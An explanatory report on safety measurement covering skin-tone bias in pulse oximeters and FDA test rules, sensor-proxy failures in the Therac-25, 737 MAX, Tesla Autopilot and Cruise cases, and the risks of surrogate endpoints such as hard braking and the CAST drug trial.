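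Full compliance would not have exposed the problem either, because two dark-skinned volunteers are too few. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In a test with eight light-skinned and two dark-skinned volunteers, the 95% margin of error on the difference in average error between the groups is about ±2.3 points, so the test couldn't distinguish a gap of 2 points from none. The international standard for oximeters, which is under revision, also requires only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone, according to Martin and colleagues.

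The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, would change both the size of the test and how manufacturers score it. It recommends at least 150 healthy participants and at least 3,000 pairs of measurements, spread over saturations from 70% to 100%. Testers would compare each participant's forehead with the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, and at least a quarter of participants should fall in each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. At least half of the darkest group should have an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or lower. No participant should have taken part in calibrating the device, because the calibration curve would already be fitted to that person's data.

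To pass, a device would have to meet three criteria:

1. A_RMS is below 3% for all participants together.
2. The largest difference in bias between any two Monk groups is below 3.5 points when true saturation is 70–85%, and below 1.5 points when it is above 85%.
3. The difference in bias across 100° of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin, is below the same two limits.

The draft asks manufacturers to show each result with 95% confidence, so the margin of error must also stay within the limit. The device in the worked example would pass the first criterion but fail the second, because its groups differ by 2 points at a saturation of 88%.

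Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit is too loose. The devices in their study differed by no more than that between light and dark skin, but still produced large gaps in missed cases. In the worked example, cutting group B's bias from 2 points to 1.5 lowers its share of missed cases only from 15.9% to 10.6%, compared with 2.3% in group A. The confidence requirement makes the limit stricter than it looks. With 38 people in each of two groups and the same invented variation between people, the margin is about ±0.7 points, so the measured gap would have to be below roughly 0.8 points to pass. But a manufacturer could shrink the margin by testing more people, which would let a larger gap pass. A limit on the rate of missed cases would address the risk to patients more directly.

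The draft had not become final guidance by October 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), it was on the FDA's second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, behind first-tier items such as guidance on AI-enabled devices. Even the final version would not bind manufacturers.

### Healthy volunteers and sick patients

Both the 2013 guidance and the 2025 draft rely on healthy volunteers, who usually have warm hands and a strong pulse. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* acknowledges that such tests give no information about people with reduced blood flow to the fingers, for example because of low blood pressure or diseased arteries.

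Benner and colleagues use pooled results from hospital studies, with a bias of 0.44 and an SD of 3.80 for white patients, and 1.16 and 4.48 for Black patients. Those figures give an A_RMS of 3.8 and 4.6, so oximeters in hospitals do not meet the laboratory pass mark for either group. Part of the extra spread in hospitals probably comes from delays between the reading and the blood sample, during which a patient's oxygen can change.

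Testing healthy volunteers is still useful because they can tolerate a brief, controlled fall in oxygen saturation to 70%. Doctors treat patients whose oxygen drops that far, so hospital studies collect few low values, as EXAKT shows. Lipnick and colleagues therefore propose making the laboratory more like a hospital. Manufacturers often warm volunteers' hands to strengthen the signal, and some data suggest that warming can hide differences between skin tones. The draft asks manufacturers to report the strength of the pulse signal but doesn't forbid warming, which the viewpoint calls a major missed opportunity.

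### Measuring skin tone

Race is a poor proxy for skin tone. In a Brazilian study, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026) measured the skin tone of 100 patients, 79 of whom described themselves as white. By individual typology angle (ITA), 65 of the 100 had brown or dark skin, including at least 44 of those who described themselves as white.

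Barros and colleagues also argue that differences between hospitals can look like device error in studies that compare patients by race. If Black patients more often attend poorly funded hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker and have weaker circulation, their readings will be worse regardless of how melanin affects the device. This is a fair objection to pooled records from many hospitals, but it applies less to the Michigan figures, which come from one hospital, or to EXAKT, which measured skin tone directly and adjusted for differences between hospitals.

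Their own study found no statistically detectable effect of skin tone on three oximeters, but it included only ten patients with dark skin and was too small to rule one out. When skin tone was measured on the back of the hand, two of the devices read about 2 points higher at the dark end of a 100° range than at the light end, with a margin of error from almost 5 points higher to about 1 point lower. Fingertip measurements of skin tone gave estimates in the opposite direction that were just as uncertain. The reference measurement may also have been weaker than EXAKT's. The paper describes analysing the blood by potentiometry and amperometry, which measure acidity and gas pressures, so the laboratory probably calculated saturation from those values instead of measuring it with a co-oximeter.

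Colour charts improve on race as a measure of skin colour but still depend on the person comparing the skin with the chart. Lipnick and colleagues note that the FDA draft defines dark skin objectively for only half of its darkest group. If that group is a quarter of the sample, a manufacturer could comply even if only 12.5% of participants had objectively dark skin. The FDA cites evidence that different people usually choose similar shades on the Monk scale, but this agreement shows only that the ratings are reliable, since raters could share the same error. The individual typology angle (ITA) varies across the body, and nobody has established which site best predicts an oximeter's error.

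### Cost and access

Lipnick and colleagues worry that requiring a 150-person study would drive cheaper oximeters off the market. They predict that only one or two manufacturers could complete the tests soon, because few laboratories in the world can run them. Prices might rise, and new designs might arrive more slowly. A clinic that can't afford an oximeter misses low oxygen in patients of every skin tone, so a stricter rule could lead to more deaths where devices are already scarce.

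The sizes of that risk and of the benefit are both uncertain. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too little evidence for firm conclusions about how much missed low oxygen leads to unequal harm, although patients whose low oxygen doctors missed generally did worse.

Manufacturers could reduce the cost and still compare groups by running an adaptive study, which starts with fewer people and adds more only if the results are unclear. An accurate and consistent device would then need a smaller test. The FDA draft already allows this design, but Lipnick and colleagues want it to state a minimum number of participants.

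## Checking that a signal shows the state it stands for

A laboratory can check a pulse oximeter's readings against arterial blood measurements, but a machine in use has no such reference, and its controller acts on whatever signals it receives from the sensors. Engineers therefore have to work out in advance when a signal could be wrong and what else would reveal the error. Investigators have documented four cases in which nobody did this well enough, involving a radiotherapy machine, an airliner, a driver-assistance system and a robotaxi.

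### The procedure

For each safety function, meaning something a system does to prevent harm, an engineer writes down five things:

1. the state that matters;
2. the signal that stands for it;
3. the conditions in which the signal and the state come apart;
4. what the safety analysis assumed about those conditions;
5. an independent signal that would expose the error.

Suppose a factory robot must stop whenever someone is inside its cage. The state is whether a person is inside, and the signal is a switch that shows whether the gate is closed. The switch can show a closed gate while someone is inside if a worker shuts the gate from the inside, climbs the fence or tapes a magnet to the switch. The safety analysis probably depends on the assumption, perhaps unstated, that nobody will do any of these things. A laser scanner that sweeps the cage floor would detect the worker in all three cases.

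The third entry takes the most work, and the errors to look for are those where the signal wrongly indicates a safe state. If the switch reads "open" when the gate is closed, the robot stops and someone repairs the switch, but nothing seems wrong if it reads "closed" while a worker is inside.

For the fifth entry, a second switch on the same gate would not be enough, because it would also read "closed" when the worker shuts the gate from the inside. If the scanner and the switch disagree, the robot can safely stop even if no one knows which is wrong.

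### Therac-25: a dose reading that fell during overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because the beam had to pass through a target and a filter that absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it hit the patient directly.

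The Therac-25 measured dose with ion chambers, which detect radiation by the electric charge it releases in a gas. At very high intensities an ion chamber saturates, meaning its output no longer keeps up with the radiation. The strong, concentrated beam saturated the chambers, so the display showed a low dose during an overdose.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron within eight seconds. The software did not register the change because the machine was still setting its magnets. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", and the display showed that 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered. The operator was used to harmless pauses and pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations put the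 patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. He died five months later. A second patient at the centre died after the same sequence of keystrokes in April.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. His own ion chamber saturated too, at first reading about 804 rads. After extending its range, he estimated the dose at above 4,000 rads. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), then measured 25,000 rads.

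AECL had seen a false low reading before, in July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The display read "no dose", and the operator tried to give the treatment five times in all. The patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but they suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position. They changed the design so that one failed switch could no longer give a false position, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

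That figure could describe the whole machine only if the switches had caused all of the risk. If a share *s* of the original risk came from the switches, and the repair made that share 100,000 times smaller, the fraction of the risk that remains is

(1 − *s*) + *s* / 100,000.

If *s* is 0.9, an invented value, about a tenth of the risk remains, so the machine is 10 times safer. AECL had told the FDA that it could "only suspect" the cause of the Hamilton overdose, which Leveson and Turner think probably came from the software. The promised improvement also delayed the discovery of a later accident. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December 1985, the hospital ruled out a malfunction partly because of that promise.

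AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. A programming error caused a second overdose at Yakima in January 1987. The program used a counter to record whether it still had to check the turntable, and zero meant that no check was needed. Each pass through the setup routine added one to the counter, which could not go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, while the console showed only the 7 rads from two earlier test exposures.

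Regulators had seen little of this before the machine went on sale, because the FDA required only a notice that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. After the Hamilton accident, the FDA audited the switch repair. Canada's radiation bureau also asked AECL to add an independent sensor to the turntable and to make dose-rate faults end the treatment instead of pausing it. AECL had done neither when the Tyler accidents happened.

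The parties disagree about what AECL knew. The company told the FDA that it first heard of the earliest accident, in Marietta, Georgia, through a lawsuit it received in March 1986. The physicist at Marietta said he had contacted AECL soon after the accident to ask whether such an overdose was possible. Hager said AECL staff told him in March 1986, eight months after the Hamilton accident, that they knew of no overexposures.

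Leveson and Turner argue that no single cause explains the overdoses, and point to poor follow-up of incidents, weak software practice, unrealistic risk figures and the removal of hardware interlocks. The older Therac-20 supports their point about interlocks. It had the same software fault as the machine at Tyler, but separate circuits stopped the beam. When students at the University of Chicago edited their entries, the fault only blew fuses. The saturated chambers hid the overdoses but did not cause them, and this led operators to repeat the dose and investigators to look elsewhere.

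In February 1987 the FDA and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. The final repairs added a position sensor on the turntable, hardware that blocked the beam when the turntable was in the wrong place, and a circuit that shut the beam off after one excessive pulse. Faults in dose measurement now ended the treatment. AECL first described the shut-off circuit as taking its input from the ion chambers, so it was independent of the software but still relied on the chambers. It could still work, because a saturated chamber may understate a huge pulse but still give a reading high enough to trigger the shut-off.

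### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumed pilot

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes, both of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, killed 346 people. On both flights, software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls. The MAX's new engines tended to pitch the nose up when the angle was already high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

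On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). A mechanic had installed the left sensor, a refurbished unit, the day before. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference was 59°. Comparing the two sensors already on board would have caught both faults.

Boeing could certify a design with one sensor because of how it had rated the hazard. Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

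The rating relied on a second proxy, which was how pilots responded in a simulator. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights had to identify several problems at once, while those in the simulator had only one, so Boeing's test measured the response to a simpler emergency than the one its rating covered.

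Boeing assumed that crews would typically react within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic", according to the congressional investigation as reported by Fortune (2020). MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, according to the Indonesian report as quoted by AirInsight, and its first movement on each accident flight took 9 or 10 seconds. At a steady rate, the stabiliser would have moved about 1 degree after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. A typical reaction time doesn't show how long the slowest crews take, and those crews are the most likely to crash. The test pilot's response is a single case, so it doesn't show how common slow responses are.

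Boeing recorded the 10-second result in six internal reports but never told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, CBS News reported. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose it. An international panel found Boeing's description of MCAS fragmented and incomplete, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. During development, Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful and cut the number of sensors needed to trigger it to one.

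Accounts of the main cause differ. Boeing told investigators that its assumptions followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its models. A draft FAA review from early 2019 found that the company had met every certification requirement, but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty (described in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, 2020). Boeing later accepted that those assumptions were wrong. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, puts much more blame on Boeing's management and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including the single sensor.

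False sensor readings triggered MCAS on both flights, but the assumption about pilots made relying on one sensor seem acceptable. The international panel's findings in the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) support this interpretation. The panel called the guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times out of date and warned that compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

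The first remedy relied on the same assumption. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions telling pilots to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor if the fault occurred. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft stayed badly out of trim. The switches were apparently back on about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down again.

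In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly.

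### Tesla Autopilot: a hand on the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. In a 2022 letter to Tesla, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote that a driver using such a system must remain "fully and continuously engaged". Tesla's cars checked this by measuring steering-wheel torque, the slight turning force a hand exerts on the wheel, and prompted the driver if they detected none for long enough.

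A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. NHTSA found signs of this problem in crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. In 11 crashes, data showed hands on the wheel but no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*. The emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all.

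Torque can be weak evidence of attention under Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence. In an invented example, attentive drivers pass the torque check 95% of the time, and distracted drivers with a hand on the wheel pass it 85% of the time. The weight of a pass as evidence of attention is then (0.95 − 0.85) / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.06. A pass from an eye-tracking camera would have a weight of about 0.65 if the camera passed 95% of attentive drivers and 20% of distracted ones. Gaze is also a proxy, since people can look at a road without taking it in, but it would fail in different conditions from torque.

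Crashes alone can't give the real rates. Some distracted drivers respond to a prompt and never crash, so the 11 cases over-represent failures of the check. They do show that a driver who is applying torque can be inattentive for long enough to cause a collision.

US regulators don't approve driver-assistance systems before sale, so NHTSA had to ask for Tesla's reasoning afterwards. In August 2022 it requested the evidence justifying how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, and details of the cabin camera's role (IoT World Today, *Tesla Autopilot Probe Moves to Next Level*, 2022). NHTSA wrote to Tesla again in 2023 after learning that customers' cars already had a setting that let drivers go for extended periods without being prompted to apply torque to the steering wheel.

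The regulator closed its investigation in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver had time to avoid or make less severe;
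- 111 departures from the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident;
- 145 departures from the road in slippery conditions.

Using torque to measure attention is most relevant to the first group, which makes up 45% of the total. Drivers in the second group may have been watching the road but believed that the car was still steering. NHTSA therefore blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver and a system that was easy to switch on and inspired confidence. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

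Tesla places more responsibility on the driver. In December 2023 it recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million in the United States, and said that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA agreed that drivers had misused the system, but treated it as something Tesla should have designed for.

The recall introduced software to make warnings more effective and show more clearly whether Autopilot was on. The second change addresses accidental switch-offs. Better warnings help only when the car detects that the driver has stopped paying attention, and in most of the 11 crashes at emergency scenes, it did not detect this until the last minute. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

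### Cruise: a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at nearly 8 mph.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the collision and could not have predicted that she would land in front of it, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). After the impact, most of her body was out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that locates objects around the car. The software classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to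 move the car out of the traffic lane. After a frontal impact, the car should have stayed where it was.

One classification should not have decided whether the car could move, even though pulling over was a sensible default for a car that had brushed against another vehicle, since it is usually safer at the kerb. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. According to Electrek (2024), the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Even without the camera, the software had tracked a person up to the moment of collision and then lost track of her. The car could have been required to account for anyone it had just hit before moving, without adding a sensor.

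The other driver caused the first collision, and the misclassification caused the dragging. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's licence to operate without drivers, partly because of what Cruise had told the authorities. According to Luu's notes on the later inquiry, the DMV's position was that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and had played a video that ended before the dragging.

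Cruise in effect treated playing a video as a sign that officials had seen what was in it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but that transmission problems had made it hard or impossible for some officials to see it. Staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they had intended to mislead anyone (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Electrek reported that more than 100 employees knew the full facts before the meetings.

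The firm's findings call for some caution. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a written report to NHTSA due 30 days after the crash.

Cruise recalled its cars' software in November 2023 so that a car would stay put after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned, and in January 2024 the company offered a settlement to the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis.

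### The four cases against the procedure

The assumptions for Tesla and Cruise are inferred from how the systems worked, since neither company's safety analysis is public.

| | Therac-25 | 737 MAX | Tesla Autopilot | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that matters | Dose reaching the patient | Angle of the wing to the airflow; pilots' response to a fault | Driver's attention | Whether a person is under the car |
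| Signal | Ion-chamber reading | One angle-of-attack sensor; response in a simulator | Torque on the steering wheel | Type of collision, as classified by software |
| What separates them | Beam strong enough to saturate the chambers | Faulty sensor; several alarms at once | Hand on the wheel, eyes elsewhere | Person below the lidar's view |
| What the analysis assumed | Programming errors could be left out | Pilots would recognise the fault and react quickly | A hand on the wheel indicates attention | After a side impact, it is safe to move |
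| Independent signal | Turntable position sensor; dose monitor with a wider range | The other sensor; simulator tests with all the alarms | Camera tracking the driver's eyes | Side camera; record of the person tracked before impact |
| What the authority had seen | Notice of equivalence to an existing product | Incomplete description of MCAS, without the 10-second result | No approval before sale; data after crashes | A video after the crash, with its content in dispute |
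| Part the proxy played | Hid overdoses that other faults caused | Triggered both crashes; the assumed response justified using one sensor | Main factor in some crashes, alongside confusion about whether the system was on | Caused the dragging, but not the first collision |
| What changed | Hardware interlocks, position sensor, faults end treatment | Both sensors in use, limits on MCAS | Stronger warnings; regulator checking whether they work | Car stays put after a similar collision |

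## Testing whether a measure predicts harm

A robotaxi company can accurately record every hard stop its cars make without knowing whether cars that brake hard less often also crash less often. Finding out requires comparing the surrogate, hard stops, with the harm it stands for, crashes. This is difficult because developers turn to surrogates when the harm is too rare to count.

### Three surrogates for crashes

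*Time-to-collision* (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another,

TTC = gap / closing speed.

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, is closing at 10 m/s, so its time to collision (TTC) is 3 seconds. Dividing the gap by the closing speed works only along a straight line. At junctions, researchers project both vehicles' outlines forward and calculate when they would first overlap. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites a comparison in which the straight-line values were off by roughly 20%, even when the TTC was below 1.5 seconds.

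*Post-encroachment time* (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If a car drives over a spot 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian has left it, the PET is 0.8 seconds. PET requires no prediction, but it can be calculated only after the danger has passed.

A *hard-braking event* is a deceleration beyond a fixed limit, such as 3 m/s². The car can detect one from its own wheel speed, without any information about other road users.

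Analysts usually count the events beyond a threshold, but they disagree about where to put it. A common choice for TTC is 1.5 seconds, while some researchers count PETs of up to 6 seconds. A strict threshold leaves few events to count, but loosening it brings in mostly ordinary driving. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, point out that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. They think such measures can be used to rank encounters by severity but not to estimate the absolute risk of a crash.

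No single time-to-collision (TTC) threshold suits every situation, because the same TTC can be harmless or dangerous. If the car in front holds its speed, the driver behind must brake at a rate of at least closing speed / (2 × TTC). At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a car closing at 2 m/s in a queue needs about 0.7 m/s², which is light braking. A car closing at 20 m/s needs 6.7 m/s², which is near the limit on a dry road even if the driver reacts instantly.

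The choice of measure also affects the result. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 33 published measures, some in several versions, to the same recordings of cars following other cars. They scored each pair of measures from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and the average was 0.65. A developer who picks a measure after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that makes its car look safer than it is.

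### Hard braking on American roads

In *From Lagging to Leading*, published in January 2026, Google researchers Li, Shahane and colleagues tested hard braking against crash records. They collected ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, about 1.7 million on some 166,000 road segments, and matched these with hard-braking events recorded in September 2025 by cars using Google's Android Auto software.

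The researchers used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would explain. In simplified form, the model for each segment is

expected crashes = miles driven × exp(β₀ + β₁ log H + other terms),

where H is the number of hard-braking events per mile. The other terms adjust for features such as road type, number of lanes and ramps. The estimate of β₁ was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, and both were statistically distinguishable from zero.

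The paper doesn't specify the base of its logarithms. If they are natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate multiplies expected crashes by 2 to the power β₁, which means about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. If they are base-10 logarithms, the increases would be about 7% and 0.6%.

An effect as small as California's is detectable only because the data set is so large. In the same model, a Californian segment with a ramp has about 3.5 times the crash rate of a similar one without, so a map of the ramps would predict crash risk there better than the braking data.

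Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, highlight a merge between two California freeways where cars braked hard about 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state. The merge had averaged a crash every six weeks for a decade. They say the braking data identified the site without the crash records. However, they label it the freeway with the highest crash rate, so they may have chosen it for its crashes. By the California estimate, 70 times as much hard braking would correspond to only about 9% more crashes.

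Most of the crashes also happened years before the braking. Li, Shahane and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their result to things that stay fairly constant, such as road layout and local driving habits.

A road agency can still use the result. Segments with recorded hard braking outnumbered those with reported crashes by 18 to 1, so the agency can list suspect segments and inspect them without waiting years for crashes. The ranking will be better in Virginia than in California.

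The study by Arora and Li gives little support to a claim about a new driving system. They state that they draw no conclusions about "location-independent driving behavior risk". They compared different roads used by broadly similar drivers, whereas a safety claim for a robotaxi requires comparing different drivers on the same roads. Readers may use the braking reports that California now requires from companies testing driverless cars to make that second comparison.

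### Fewer hard stops, more crashes

Suppose two driving systems each encounter 1,000 conflicts in which only hard braking will prevent a crash. System A brakes hard in 998 of them and crashes in 2. System B brakes hard in 980 and crashes in 20, because it detects the danger too late. B has fewer hard-braking events than A but ten times as many crashes.

The number of crashes is the product of two factors:

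crashes = conflicts × chance of a crash in each conflict.

Hard braking mostly follows the first factor, so it is adequate for ranking roads if drivers are about equally good at avoiding crashes on all of them. But a new driving system can change the second factor. If an update halved B's conflicts to 500, its hard-braking events would fall to 490, but B would still crash 10 times, five times as often as A.

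Hard-braking counts can also overstate danger. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) notes that drivers often brake or swerve more sharply than they need to. An automated driving system that brakes hard for shadows would have a high count without having met any traffic conflicts.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a surrogate must do to replace the real outcome in a medical trial. Let T be the treatment (here, the choice of driving system), S the surrogate and Y the outcome. Prentice's central condition is

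P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome. The treatment must also affect the surrogate, and the surrogate must affect the outcome.

Hard braking fails this condition in the example. If system A met 982 conflicts, it would brake hard about 980 times and crash about twice. System B also brakes hard 980 times but crashes 20 times. The surrogate has the same value for both systems, but the expected number of crashes is ten times higher for system B.

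The medical guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. To check the central condition for two driving systems, a developer needs crash counts for both, but the surrogate was supposed to make those counts unnecessary. The criteria also don't account for causes that the surrogate and the outcome share, according to *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*.

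### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can meet formal criteria of this kind and still get the direction of the effect wrong. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate improves the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives it in symbols as

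ACE(T → S) > 0 and ACE(S → Y) > 0, but ACE(T → Y) < 0,

where ACE is the average causal effect of one thing on another, and higher values of S and Y are better.

This can happen when an average combines unlike cases. In the following invented example, a software update reduces near misses on motorways, where few lead to injuries, but increases them at pedestrian crossings, where a much larger share do.

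| | Near misses before | Near misses after | Injuries per near miss | Injuries before | Injuries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crossings | 100 | 150 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 1,100 | 650 | | 3 | 3.5 |

Near misses fall by 41% and expected injuries rise by 17%, although avoiding a near miss reduces the risk of injury in both places.

VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. He proposed three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out. Applied to a driving system, they are:

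- Might the change do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate? An update could lengthen the gap to the car in front and also make the system slower to recognise cyclists.
- Might something else cause both the surrogate and the harm? Busy junctions produce both hard braking and crashes, so smoother braking there might prevent no crashes at all.
- Might the change affect the surrogate for different people from those whose safety depends on it? The update in the table mainly helps motorway traffic, while most of the injuries happen at crossings.

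Answering "probably not" to all three questions justifies more confidence in the surrogate, but the answers are still judgements. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) try to quantify the risk in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*. Their method starts with a study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. It then estimates how likely the paradox is in a new study that measures only the surrogate, if the relationship between the two has shifted by a stated amount. A developer is in much the same position when it has crash data for one software version but only near-miss data for the next.

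### CAST: suppressed heartbeats and extra deaths

Heart attack survivors are at greater risk of sudden death if their hearts often produce extra beats, known as ventricular premature beats. Certain drugs suppress these beats, and in the 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also save lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes its design. Investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. For the main comparison, they randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone they compared.

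After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug and 26 among 743 on placebo. Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so using them as additional surrogates would not have revealed the danger.

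The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Premature beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the heart. The drugs may also have done a separate harm that outweighed any benefit. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the second possibility in general terms. If a treatment has a lethal side effect, a surrogate can predict which patients will die even though using that treatment to improve the surrogate saves nobody.

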